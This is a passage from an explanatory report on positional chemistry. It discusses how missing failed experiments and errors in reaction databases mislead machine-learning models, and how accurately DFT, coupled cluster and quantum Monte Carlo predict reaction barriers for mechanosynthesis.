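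Only the surface experiments here record how to assemble something by position. They show that a tip can expose a reactive carbon and join it to a chosen partner, but they mostly use electrical pulses and flat molecules that lie loosely on salt. A carbon atom on diamond is part of a rigid lattice, with other reactive sites close by if the surface is bare. Results on salt are therefore little help in predicting where a carbon would bond on diamond, or whether the tool would release it.

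## Missing and unreliable results in the chemical literature

Ordinary chemistry, done in flasks, has a far larger record than positional chemistry. Chemists have published tens of millions of reactions, and for about a decade researchers have trained models on them to predict which substances will react and how well. The results have been mixed, largely because chemists seldom publish failed experiments. Some published results are also wrong.

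### What a reaction database contains

The commercial database Reaxys collects reactions from journals and patents. A free collection, usually called USPTO after the US patent office, consists of reactions that software extracted from patent text. A complete entry lists the starting materials, product, catalyst, solvent, temperature and yield, which is the amount of product as a percentage of the maximum the starting materials could give.

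Many database entries are incomplete. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) studied Reaxys entries for published examples of the Suzuki coupling, in which a palladium catalyst joins two ring-shaped groups. After they discarded entries without a yield, 16,748 remained, and about a fifth of these gave no temperature. According to *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, databases also leave out how chemists purified their reagents, mixed them and raised the temperature. A model cannot guess these details as another chemist often can.

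Beker and colleagues also checked 50 random entries from each database. About half of the USPTO entries and a tenth of the Reaxys entries had possible errors. With samples this small, the true share for Reaxys could be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

Failed reactions are missing for two reasons, which *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Boser, Spies and Glorius, 2026) calls selection bias and reporting bias. Selection bias arises because chemists choose familiar reactions that they expect to work, so nobody tries most of the others. Reporting bias arises when they try a reaction, get little or no product, and leave it out of the paper. Often they adjust the conditions until the reaction works and publish only the conditions that worked. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* covers a popular reaction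 that joins nitrogen to a ring. Chemists report at least 5,000 new examples of it a year, and the yields are skewed high in both papers and patents.

A reaction can fail by not occurring or by giving a different product. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, consider the second kind of failure especially useful for training because it shows what the molecules did instead. Chemists may leave good measurements of such a product unpublished because the product is not relevant to the paper's argument. *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* calls these "orphan" data. In positional chemistry, they would include any unpublished measurements of carbon atoms that bonded firmly in the wrong place.

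### How missing failures mislead a model

Suppose chemists attempt a reaction 1,000 times and it succeeds 300 times. If they publish all the successes but only 16 of the 700 failures, about 95% of the published attempts are successes. A model trained on the publications will then predict about a 95% chance of success, when the actual rate is 30%.

Testing a model on publications set aside from its training data, the usual method, would not reveal the problem. A model that always predicts success would be right 95% of the time on those publications but only 30% of the time in the laboratory. The error grows when each step depends on the one before. A model that gives each step a 95% chance of success would give ten steps in a row a 60% chance of finishing without a failure, while the true chance, at 30% per step, is about six in a million.

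In this example, a success is about 44 times as likely to reach print as a failure. If that ratio is the same for every reaction, then

published odds = 44 × true odds

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The table applies this to four reactions.

| True success rate | Success rate among published attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 31% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 30% | 95% |
| 60% | 98.5% |

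The order of the reactions is still correct, so the model could help a chemist choose which of two to try first. If the ratio were known, dividing by it would also recover the true success rates. But estimating the ratio requires an unfiltered set of attempts, and the ratio varies in practice. If chemists never publish a reaction's failures, it will seem to work every time, whatever its true success rate.

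### Failures from old notebooks

In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College tried to recover unreported failures for one kind of chemistry. Their laboratory made crystals by heating metal compounds in water with amines, which are organic molecules containing nitrogen. They assembled nearly 4,000 experiments, including failures transcribed from unpublished notes, according to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016). They then trained a model to predict whether a recipe would produce a crystal.

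When the Haverford College team tried its model on new amines, 89% of the recommended reactions succeeded, compared with 78% for experienced chemists, ChemistryViews reports. This showed that a laboratory's discarded results could be useful, but not how much the failures contributed, because the model was compared with human chemists rather than with the same model trained on less data. Raber reports in *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* that the team put the database online and invited other laboratories to add their failures.

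The Haverford group later found that recording failed experiments does not correct for bias in which experiments chemists choose to run. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) counted the amines in 5,010 crystal structures of this type in the Cambridge Structural Database. Of the 415 amines, 70 (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures.

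They tested whether the popular amines worked better by buying 55 amines of similar cost and trying about ten random recipes with each. At least one recipe gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines and for 21 of the 28 unpopular or unused ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that chemists had settled on the best amines. Chemists had also settled on one acidity, close to that of the first published recipe, although the reaction worked over a wide range.

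The team then trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 chosen at random, with failures included in both datasets. On 110 new reactions, the best model trained on random choices was right 79% of the time and identified 85% of the reactions that worked, compared with 69% and 46% for the best model trained on human choices.

The test slightly favoured the second model, because the new reactions were also random. In a follow-up on two amines for which the models recommended different recipes, the model trained on human choices did a little better, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12. But for six other amines, the model trained on human choices had no recommendations of its own, while the second model found at least one working recipe for each.

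### Models that learn habits

Beker and colleagues asked whether a model could choose the solvent and base for a Suzuki coupling, given the two molecules to be joined. They mainly compared it with a "popularity baseline", which always recommends whatever chemists use most often.

For the base, the best network matched the published choice 81% of the time, compared with 77% for the baseline. For the solvent, sorted into six broad classes, it did so 52% of the time, compared with 30%. The paper's conclusion that such models offer no meaningful predictions therefore seems too strong for solvents, if the aim is to predict what a chemist would do. However, three previously published models were no better than chance at predicting which conditions work best. The team found 316 pairs of experiments in which chemists had joined the same two molecules under different conditions, with yields more than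 10 percentage points apart. The models picked the better conditions in 35%, 47% and 51% of the pairs.

The team's best network also predicted yields poorly. Its typical error was 15.6 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for guessing the average yield, 77%, for every reaction. This is partly because chemists rarely repeat a successful coupling under worse conditions, so there are few direct comparisons to learn from.

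A model trained on published reactions can learn patterns in how results are published rather than the chemistry. *Data in chemistry* (2024), from HITS, a research institute in Heidelberg, describes work on about 2,000 nickel-catalysed couplings taken from the literature. The features that mattered most to the model encoded the scale of the reaction or the type of publication.

### Can a model fill in the failures?

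The clearest way to measure the effect of missing failures is to remove failures from a complete dataset. In *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*, Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues (2022) ran case studies on experimental error, selection bias and reporting bias. Glorius, who worked on both studies, and his co-authors write in the 2026 paper that reporting bias did the most harm to yield predictions. This makes sense, because random errors partly cancel when a model has many examples, while missing failures all push its predictions upwards.

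Boser and colleagues have since tried to infer which reactions fail from those known to succeed. They hide some of the known successes as "spies" in a pool of reactions with unknown outcomes, then train a model to distinguish the remaining successes from everything in the pool. The spies tend to score fairly high because they resemble the known successes. The team treats any reaction in the pool that scores below nearly all the spies as a probable failure and adds it to the training data.

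Tests of the method used datasets from high-throughput experimentation, in which robots run hundreds or thousands of small reactions and record every yield. In a set of 3,955 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, 91% of the inferred failures were real. A model trained only on successes had an average error of 11.1 percentage points. Adding the inferred failures reduced this to 6.8, and training on all the real results reduced it to 4.0.

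The effect was larger in a more varied set of 11,328 reactions, of which less than 29% gave a yield above 20%. The three errors there were 27.9, 12.3 and about 7 points. The method closed a third of the gap between using only successes and using complete data in one other dataset, and just under half of it in another.

This works considerably better than ignoring the problem, but Boser and colleagues created the bias themselves by hiding known failures. The method also assumes that the reported successes are a random sample of everything that works, and chemists' real choices can be far from random, as Jia's amines show. In *Revealing the Relationship Between Publication Bias and Chemical Reactivity with Contrastive Learning*, Gao, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) instead try to extract information from the bias, using which starting materials chemists report together.

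Toniato and colleagues tested how much real or simulated failed reactions help to train a model when successful ones are scarce. Their starting model, a language model trained on patents, predicted the correct product for 54.9% of a set of test reactions, such as those in which a bromine atom attaches to a ring. Further training on 22 successful reactions alone made no difference. Adding 748 failed reactions, with a method that rewards the model for likely successes and penalises likely failures, raised the accuracy to 58.6%. Ordinary training on 220 successful reactions and no failed ones raised it to 68.5%.

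In this test, 198 additional successes were much more useful than 748 failures, so we should be cautious about treating failures as a substitute for successes. A record of positional reactions would need to include both.

### Published results that are wrong

Besides the gaps left by unpublished failures, the chemical literature contains errors that give the model false examples. *Organic Syntheses*, a journal founded in 1921, provides a rare measure of how often careful chemists write procedures that others can't repeat. The journal accepts a procedure only after it has been repeated in the laboratory of an editorial board member. Robert Bergman and Rick Danheiser reported in 2016 that the journal had rejected about 7.5% of submissions since 2010 because the checkers could not reproduce the results. The share is probably higher in ordinary papers, because chemists who submit to *Organic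 Syntheses* describe their procedures in unusual detail, knowing that someone will check them.

A reproducible result can also be mislabeled. This was the main issue in the dispute over the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory where robots mix and heat powders to make inorganic compounds. In November 2023, its developers, led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder, reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted, according to Chemistry World. Software identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged.

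In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and University College London disputed the A-Lab's identifications of its products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. One objection concerned disorder. For example, a computer may predict a crystal in which two metals alternate regularly, but in the real powder they may occupy the same sites at random. The two structures can produce very similar diffraction patterns, and chemists may have known the disordered version for years.

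Ceder first replied that a person could analyse the diffraction patterns better, but that the paper aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. A formal response, *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), later acknowledged the concerns about identification and novelty. According to Briefly's summary, also titled *Author Correction*, the team re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and withdrew the other four as inconclusive. The team also explained that "novel" meant new to the platform that made the predictions, not necessarily new to science.

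The correction largely concedes the point about novelty. The two sides still disagree strongly about identification, although reviewers did examine the new analysis. Identification matters more for a training set, because a model can learn as much from making an old compound as a new one. But if the software consistently mistakes disordered crystals for ordered ones, more experiments will only add more wrong labels. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) has since raised the same problem about a compound that Microsoft's MatterGen program had proposed as new.

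CBN's experiments on silicon carry a similar risk, because the company infers the products from microscope images. If it has misidentified the four-carbon chain, for example, all 72 reported successes with that product have the same wrong label.

### Efforts to collect better data

The Open Reaction Database, which chemists from universities and companies launched in 2021, records experiments in a common format with fields for amounts, conditions and outcomes, including failures. It holds roughly two million reactions, but the great majority come from the same patents as the USPTO dataset, so its format has been more of an advance than its contents.

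High-throughput datasets are much smaller but routinely include poor results. Boser and colleagues used public ones ranging from 779 to 11,328 reactions, and cite another, from 2025, with about 40,000. The set of 11,328 reactions covers only about a thousandth of the 11.5 million combinations that its designers considered. *Extracting Mechanistic Information from an Open Data Set* notes that researchers have recently been releasing more of these datasets.

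Datasets from robotic experiments can also be unreliable. Robots dispense such small volumes that slight errors can change a yield, and Ismail, Landrum and Riniker (2026) point out in *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* that the results are skewed towards low yields. They trained a simple model on one of these datasets and tested it on 187 reactions from outside it. The model predicted a yield below 50% for every reaction, including many that worked well. This skew is roughly the opposite of publication bias, and the test suggests that a model can learn to underestimate yields as easily as to overestimate them.

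Some investors are paying for laboratories whose main product is training data. Periodic Labs started in 2025 with about $300 million; one of its founders, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, also co-wrote the A-Lab paper. The company named negative results as one benefit of running its own automated laboratories. Lila Sciences has a similar plan. These companies may record their failures thoroughly, but they have commercial reasons to keep those records private, as CBN has done with the data from its June 2026 experiments.

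Simpler measures might also help. HITS suggests that electronic notebooks should require chemists to choose a statement from a drop-down menu before closing an experiment. A rule like this would suit positional chemistry, where few groups work and each attempt takes considerable effort. The Nottingham group's unsuccessful work on diamond, for instance, is known mainly from Moriarty's later remarks.

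### When calculation could replace failed experiments

Records of failed reactions may matter less where chemists can calculate what will happen. Quantum chemistry applies the same equations to reactions that work and reactions that do not. If a calculation gives a barrier of 1 eV, a chemist can predict that the reaction will not happen at 4 K, even if nobody has published an attempt. Toniato's experiment gives this some support, because many of its 748 failures came from a program that predicts where a ring will react, and they still improved the model.

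*Yield Smarter, Not Harder* compared models that used properties from DFT calculations with models that used simple descriptions of which atoms are connected. The DFT properties reduced the average error from 4.5 to 3.3 percentage points on one dataset, but brought little or no benefit on the other three. These were properties of the separate molecules, such as their electron energies. Ismail and colleagues did not calculate the barriers of the reactions, so the result is weak evidence about how well a full calculation would do.

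The argument is stronger for positional chemistry than for reactions in a flask. A flask contains solvent, impurities and a catalyst that may change form during the reaction, and the yield also depends on how well the chemist recovers the product. CBN's experiments use one tool molecule and one cold surface in a vacuum, so a calculation has to account for far fewer factors.

Someone still has to decide which reactions to calculate. Eleven of CBN's failed carbon placements left features that the team could not explain, so it did not know which products to model. Other failures came from equipment problems, such as broken tools and blurred images. A calculation that assumes an intact, perfectly aligned tool would not predict any of these. If researchers can keep full details of only some failures, the most useful would be those where a calculation had predicted success.

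## How accurately quantum chemistry predicts reactions

A chemist can in principle calculate whether a reaction will happen without experimental data on it or any similar reaction. Physicists have known the laws that govern electrons in molecules since the 1920s. However, exact calculations are feasible only for very small molecules, so larger ones require approximations. Depending on the method, the errors can change a predicted reaction rate by a factor of ten or ten million.

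### From the equation to a barrier

The calculation starts from the Schrödinger equation:

HΨ = EΨ

The wavefunction Ψ describes where all the electrons are likely to be, and E is the energy. H represents all the contributions to the energy: the electrons' motion, their attraction to the nuclei, and the repulsion between particles of the same charge. The chemist supplies only the kinds of nuclei, their positions, and the number of electrons. The other inputs are constants of nature.

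Repeating the calculation for many arrangements of the nuclei gives an energy landscape. Stable molecules sit in the valleys, and a reaction goes from one valley to another over the lowest pass between them, called the transition state. The height of the pass above the starting valley is the reaction barrier.

Exact calculations are difficult because electrons repel one another, so the position of each depends on the positions of all the others. A wavefunction for n electrons therefore has 3n coordinates. Recording its value at ten points along each coordinate would take 1,000 numbers for one electron and 10³⁰ for the ten electrons in a molecule of methane. There are much better ways to store a wavefunction, but the computing resources needed by every known exact method for ordinary computers still grow exponentially with the number of electrons.

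### What each method leaves out

Density functional theory (DFT) uses the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space, instead of the wavefunction. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. In the 1960s physicists proved that it determines the energy exactly, but one part of the formula, the exchange-correlation functional, remains unknown. This part accounts for the quantum effects that keep electrons apart.

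Chemists have proposed hundreds of approximate functionals. The fastest to compute are semi-local, meaning they use only the density and related quantities at each point. Hybrid functionals add some exchange energy calculated from the orbitals, the individual electron waves that make up the density. Double hybrids also use orbitals that no electron occupies. Most functionals describe the weak attraction between separate molecules poorly, so chemists usually add a correction for it.

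Coupled cluster theory keeps the wavefunction and improves it in stages. It starts from a simple approximation, Φ, in which each electron responds only to the average position of the others. It then mixes in arrangements with electrons moved to higher orbitals:

Ψ = exp(T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …) Φ

T₁ moves one electron, T₂ moves two together, and so on. Including every term would give an exact result. CCSD(T), the usual reference method, includes one- and two-electron moves in full and estimates the effect of three-electron moves.

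Quantum Monte Carlo uses random sampling. In diffusion Monte Carlo, the most common version for accurate work, a program moves a large set of imaginary electron arrangements at random, copying those with low energy and deleting those with high energy. A wavefunction is positive in some regions and negative in others, and the method requires the boundaries between them, which in practice come from a less computationally demanding calculation. Errors in these boundaries cause the fixed-node error, which is usually the largest source of inaccuracy.

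| Method | Growth of cost with size n | Effect of doubling the size | Practical size, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-local DFT | n³ | 8 times the cost | Hundreds of atoms, sometimes thousands |
| Hybrid DFT | n⁴ | 16 times | A few hundred atoms |
| Diffusion Monte Carlo | About n³, from a high base | About 8 times | Around 100 atoms |
| CCSD(T) | n⁷ | 128 times | 20 to 30 atoms |
| CCSDT(Q), which adds quadruple moves | n⁹ | 512 times | Around ten atoms |

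The last row shows a serious limit. *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo* (Lambie, López Ríos and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of molecules with 15 or 16 atoms in total. It found that CCSDT(Q) required too much computation even at this size, except with very crude descriptions of the orbitals.

Seventh-power methods can handle molecules far larger than a helium atom, the limit sometimes claimed in online debates about nanotechnology. *Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules* (Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues, 2024) ran one such method, CCSD(T), without shortcuts on two stacked molecules of coronene, a flat hydrocarbon, with 72 atoms between them. "Local" versions of CCSD(T) can handle larger systems because they treat electrons that are far apart more approximately. *Interactions between Large Molecules* (Al-Hamdani,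 Nagy and colleagues, 2020) applied one to a complex of 132 atoms. The whole study, which covered eight complexes with both coupled cluster and Monte Carlo, used about 1.7 million processor hours, or seven years on a 28-core computer.

Each of these calculations gives the energy of one arrangement of atoms, and finding a transition state can take hundreds of them. Chemists therefore usually search for the path with DFT and recalculate the energies of a few important points with coupled cluster. If DFT finds the wrong path, coupled cluster will give an accurate energy for the wrong transition state.

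### Errors on standard tests

Chemists measure how far a functional can be trusted by comparing its results with more accurate calculations on a large collection of small molecules. The usual collection is GMTKN55, which has 1,505 energies in 55 groups. BH9 concentrates on reactions and has 898 barriers, one in each direction for 449 reactions. *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)* (Liang and Head-Gordon, 2025) is newer and broader, with 8,377 entries that include metal compounds and the effects of electric fields.

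The table gives average errors in kcal/mol. The GMTKN55 scores come from *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and the BH9 errors from *Benefits of Range-separated Hybrid and Double-Hybrid Functionals* (Santra, Calinsky and Martin, 2022). Skala is a machine-learned functional from Microsoft. The figures for PBE and B3LYP include the standard correction for weak attraction. Without it, their BH9 errors are lower, averaging 7.41 and 4.67 kcal/mol respectively.

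| Functional | Type | GMTKN55 score | BH9 barriers | BH9 barriers, boron and silicon reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBE (corrected) | Semi-local | – | 10.09 | 6.42 |
| B97M-V | Semi-local | 5.56 | 5.18 | 2.75 |
| B3LYP (corrected) | Hybrid | 6.38 | 5.54 | 3.79 |
| ωB97X-V | Hybrid | 3.96 | 2.39 | 1.86 |
| ωB97M-V | Hybrid | 3.23 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| ωB97M(2) | Double hybrid | – | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| Skala-1.1 | Learned | 2.80 | – | – |

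The GMTKN55 score gives extra weight to groups with small energies, so a score of 3 does not mean a typical barrier is off by 3 kcal/mol. The BH9 figures are plain averages, so they are more useful here. The best functionals come close to chemical accuracy (1 kcal/mol), while corrected PBE, which is popular for solids and surfaces because it needs little computing time, has errors ten times as large.

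Barriers are harder to calculate than reaction energies, which are the differences in energy between the products and the starting materials. One group in GMTKN55 contains 76 barriers, and another contains the energies of the same reactions. Luise and colleagues report that revPBE, a relative of PBE, had an average error of 7.8 kcal/mol for the barriers and 2.8 for the reaction energies. For ωB97M-V, the errors were 1.3 and 0.9.

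Going from hybrids to double hybrids brings a smaller improvement. Liang and Head-Gordon tested 29 functionals and found that double hybrids lowered the average error by about 25% compared with the best hybrids, though they need more careful use. Functionals that predicted energies well also did not always do well on the electric-field tests. Accuracy in electric fields matters for scanning tunnelling microscopes, which create strong fields between tip and sample whenever the operator applies a voltage.

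A low average error can also come from errors that cancel. Santra and colleagues found that the double hybrid PBE0-DH had an error of 1.77 kcal/mol on the BH9 barriers. When they added the standard correction for weak attraction, which should make the physics more realistic, the error rose to 2.93 kcal/mol. The original error was low partly because two mistakes offset each other, and they might not do so in a different kind of reaction.

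The results in the boron and silicon column are mildly encouraging for work on silicon, but these are reactions of ordinary isolated molecules, and none of the BH9 reactions takes place on a crystal surface.

### What an error does to a rate

The rate formula from the first section shows how much these errors matter. If the true barrier is E and the calculated one is too high by ΔE, then

true rate / calculated rate = exp(−E / kT) / exp(−(E + ΔE) / kT) = exp(ΔE / kT)

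The barrier cancels out of the ratio of predicted to true rate, so a given error in the barrier changes slow and fast reaction rates by the same factor. The attempt frequency A also cancels if it is calculated correctly. Since kT is 0.596 kcal/mol at 300 K and 0.153 at 77 K, an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the rate by the factors of about 5 and 700 given in the first section. Santra and colleagues suggest 1.4 kcal/mol as an alternative accuracy standard for reactions, because an error of that size changes a room-temperature rate tenfold.

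By this formula, the average BH9 error of ωB97M-V corresponds to a factor of 12 in the reaction rate at room temperature and 18,000 at 77 K. For corrected PBE, the room-temperature factor is about 20 million, enough to predict that a reaction takes a second when it actually takes months.

Designers of a machine often need to know only that the intended reaction is much faster than any unwanted one, not its exact rate. This depends on the difference between the two reactions' barriers. For the wrong product to appear less than once in a million reactions, the unwanted barrier must be higher by kT × ln(10⁶), which is 8.2 kcal/mol at 300 K and 2.1 kcal/mol at 77 K. If the calculated difference could be wrong by 3 kcal/mol, a cautious designer would look for calculated differences of at least 11.2 and 5.1 kcal/mol, respectively.

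Cooling thus makes rates harder to predict but safe designs easier to find, as long as the wanted reaction still happens fast enough. This supports part of Drexler's case, since a designer can discard every reaction whose outcome is too uncertain to predict. But the safety margin covers only the unwanted reactions that someone thought to calculate.

### Why the formula fails at 4 K

Most of CBN's experiments took place at about 4 K, where the rate formula is no longer useful. For a barrier of 0.5 eV at 4.4 K, it gives about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ reactions per second, and a 1 kcal/mol error changes this by a factor of 10⁵⁰. The formula assumes that atoms go over the barrier using heat. At this temperature there is almost no heat available, and any reaction that does occur happens because an atom tunnels through the barrier. For a barrier with a flat top and vertical sides, the chance of getting through on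 each attempt is roughly

P = exp(−2w√(2mE) / ħ)

where w is the width of the barrier, m is the mass of the atom and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Temperature does not appear in it. Suppose the barrier is 0.5 eV high and 0.05 nanometres wide, and the atom makes 10¹³ attempts a second. A hydrogen atom would get through about two million times a second, while a carbon atom, which is twelve times as heavy, would get through about once in 600 years.

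Real barriers are rounded, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show which errors matter. Raising the barrier by 1 kcal/mol slows the hydrogen by a factor of two and the carbon by a factor of ten. Making it 10% wider slows the hydrogen by a factor of five and the carbon by a factor of about 200. A useful prediction at 4 K therefore needs the shape of the whole path as well as the barrier height.

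Errors in a calculated barrier matter less when mechanical force drives the reaction. In the hydrogen-removal calculation by Barrera and colleagues, a barrier of about 1.2 eV fell to zero as the tool approached. If it fell linearly over 0.1 nanometres, an error of 1 kcal/mol would shift the point where the barrier disappears by less than 4 picometres, and an error of 7 kcal/mol would shift it by about 25. CBN's operators move the probe in steps of 50 picometres until something happens, so even with the larger error, the reaction would occur at most one step earlier or later than predicted.

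Errors in calculated barriers that would spoil a prediction for a reaction in a flask can therefore be harmless when an operator can keep pushing the tool closer until the barrier disappears. They still matter if pushing also lowers the barrier to an unwanted reaction, because the outcome then depends on which barrier disappears first. They also matter when the tool withdraws and one of several strained bonds has to break. If the bonds are similar, the errors in their energies partly cancel, but if the energies are very close, no current method can reliably predict which bond will break.

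### Hard cases for mechanosynthesis

Building with single molecules involves several situations that are unusually difficult to calculate.

Stretched bonds are one source of error. *Performance of a Nonempirical Density Functional on Molecules and Hydrogen-Bonded Complexes* (2016) notes that transition states contain stretched bonds and that semi-local functionals tend to underestimate barriers as a result. The main cause is self-interaction, in which an approximate functional has each electron partly repelled by its own contribution to the density. This false repulsion is weaker when the electron is spread out. Electrons in a transition state are already spread over partly broken bonds, so the functional makes the transition state's energy too low. Luise and colleagues report average errors of 23 kcal/mol for revPBE and 11 kcal/mol for ωB97M-V in a GMTKN55 group designed to expose this problem.

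Coupled cluster has trouble with stretched bonds for a different reason. CCSD(T) assumes that one arrangement of electrons in orbitals is a good starting point, which it then corrects. When a double or triple bond breaks, several arrangements become equally important, and the corrections are no longer enough. Chemists call such cases "multireference". Drexler's carbon-placing tool would pass through a multireference state on every cycle, because twisting its double bond by 90 degrees separates the two electrons of the pi bond.

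Multireference methods begin with several arrangements of the electrons, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of electrons treated this way. Researchers usually limit them to the few electrons that matter most and account for the rest with a less demanding method. *Pushing the accuracy of on-top functionals with agent-driven supervised learning* (2026) does this with COF26, a density functional designed to work with a multireference wavefunction. COF26 scored 3.64 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, between the two best hybrids in the table. This is a good result for a method that should also handle breaking bonds, although researchers still have to choose which electrons to include in the multireference treatment.

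Several radicals close together cause similar difficulties. When CBN's two-carbon tool approaches a site with two hydrogens removed, three unpaired electrons lie within about a nanometre, and their spins can line up in different ways with similar energies. DFT often mixes these arrangements and gives an energy that matches none of them. Liang and Head-Gordon removed questionable entries from their database, especially those that this problem may have affected. This makes the database a fairer test of functionals, but its average errors probably understate the error for a radical tool above a bare surface.

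Excited states matter whenever light or an electric current drives the reaction. Standard DFT and CCSD(T) calculate the lowest-energy state, but Feringa's motors turn after absorbing light, and CBN uses a voltage to remove the iodine from its tools. The usual extension of DFT to excited states is commonly wrong by several kcal/mol and can fail badly where two states have nearly the same energy. An underrated advantage of mechanosynthesis is that mechanical reactions at zero voltage mostly avoid this problem, which makes them easier to predict.

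A surface is too large to calculate in full, so chemists either cut out a small cluster and cap its edges with hydrogen or treat a small patch as if it repeated forever. CCSD(T) is usually practical only for the cluster, which may not bend or share electrons as the real crystal does. For years researchers disagreed over whether the paired atoms on bare silicon lie level or tilt, partly because the two models gave different answers.

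Calculations on repeating patches generally require functionals that take little compute. *Practical and accurate density functionals for transition-metal heterogeneous catalysis* (2026) tested one such functional, BEEF-vdW, which was designed for surface chemistry, on gas-phase reactions. For one barrier that CCSD(T) puts at 42 kcal/mol, BEEF-vdW gave 28. Methods that need more compute came closer, and the best gave 39. Diamond is easier to model than the metals used as catalysts because its electrons stay mostly in well-defined bonds, but a functional that underestimates gas-phase barriers will probably also underestimate barriers on diamond.

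### When the reference methods disagree

All these error figures depend on the reference calculations being right. There is good reason to trust those calculations for small molecules, because coupled cluster and Monte Carlo make different approximations and usually agree. Al-Hamdani and colleagues tested whether the two methods still agree for larger molecules by calculating how strongly molecules attract each other in eight complexes of 48 to 132 atoms, in which no covalent bonds join the molecules.

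The two methods agreed within 0.5 kcal/mol for five complexes, allowing for the estimated errors. For the other three, CCSD(T) gave a stronger attraction by at least 1.5, 2.9 and 8.3 kcal/mol. The largest gap, for a fullerene inside a carbon-based ring, changes the predicted binding constant at room temperature by a factor of about a million.

The disagreement also affected which functional looked accurate. One version of DFT with a correction for weak attraction closely matched Monte Carlo, while another matched CCSD(T). A researcher with only one of these reference methods would have judged the functional that matched it accurate and the other poor, and might have chosen the wrong one.

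Schäfer and colleagues traced much of the gap to the "(T)" in CCSD(T), which estimates the effect of three electrons moving together. It omits a term for how other electrons weaken the interaction between these three. This term is small in small molecules but important in large flat ones, whose electrons shift easily. In a metal, where electrons move freely, omitting it makes the calculated energy infinite.

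For the stacked pair of coronene molecules, CCSD(T) gave an attraction of 21.1 kcal/mol. Restoring the missing term reduced this to 19.3, close to the Monte Carlo value of 18.1. The same calculation needed too much computing power for the ball and ring, so the team estimated the effect from a trend in smaller systems. This lowered the attraction from 41.7 to 35.6 kcal/mol, compared with 31.1 from Monte Carlo. The two values still differed by about 1 kcal/mol after allowing for the errors in both.

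Fishman, Martin and Boese (2026), in *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems*, accept that CCSD(T) makes the attraction too strong but think the error is smaller. They object that Schäfer's correction approximates a full treatment of triple excitations and omits quadruple excitations, which partly offset the correction. They used more complete calculations on stacks of smaller molecules to estimate that CCSDT(Q) would give 19.9 kcal/mol for the coronene pair. That puts the error of CCSD(T) at about 0.8 kcal/mol, less than half of Schäfer's figure. They attribute the remaining 1.8 kcal/mol gap from the Monte Carlo result to that method's fixed-node error.

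Lambie and colleagues showed that the fixed-node error can be this important, though in a different kind of system. For two hydrogen-bonded acetic acid molecules, Monte Carlo gave an attraction of 20.1 kcal/mol and coupled cluster gave 19.5. Improving the boundaries in the Monte Carlo wavefunction lowered its result to 19.65, which agrees with coupled cluster within the statistical error. Monte Carlo had made the attraction too strong here, but it gives the weaker attraction for the coronene pair, so this result cannot be assumed to apply there.

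The most likely explanation is that both methods are somewhat wrong for large flat molecules. Nobody has yet calculated CCSDT(Q) directly for the coronene pair, and the attraction is very difficult to measure accurately enough to settle the matter.

This is a problem for designs that rely on weak attraction between large carbon surfaces, such as nested nanotubes. It matters much less for placing a carbon atom on diamond, where the bonds are strong and the electrons do not shift easily. For those reactions, stretched bonds and nearby radicals are better reasons to doubt CCSD(T).

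### Learned functionals

Machine learning can improve DFT without adding much computation. Researchers train a neural network to produce the unknown functional instead of designing it by hand. They then use this functional in an ordinary DFT calculation, so the known parts of the energy remain exact.

Luise and colleagues trained Skala-1.1 on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from calculations at the CCSD(T) level or better. The data included the energy needed to break molecules into atoms, reaction paths, and the attraction between molecules. The network starts from the same information as a semi-local functional but also learns how distant parts of the density affect each other. Removing this ability roughly doubled the error.

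Skala had the lowest error of the eight functionals compared on 32 of the 55 groups in GMTKN55, and its computing time grows with the size of the molecule like that of a semi-local functional. But its average error on the 76 reaction barriers was 1.75 kcal/mol, slightly worse than ωB97M-V's, and its error in the self-interaction group was 12.7 kcal/mol. It also did poorly on the relative energies of different cages of 60 carbon atoms, with an error of 8.2 kcal/mol against 2.4 for the much older B3LYP. Large all-carbon structures like these are closer to a diamond machine part than most of the molecules in the test are.

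The training data explain some of the weaknesses. The largest part of the training set covers the energies needed to break molecules into atoms, and it contains only single-reference molecules, which have one dominant arrangement of electrons. In a separate test of 200 such energies, Skala had an average error of 0.92 kcal/mol on the 183 single-reference cases and 1.23 on the whole set. Its average error on the 17 multireference cases must therefore be about 4.6 kcal/mol, five times that on the single-reference cases.

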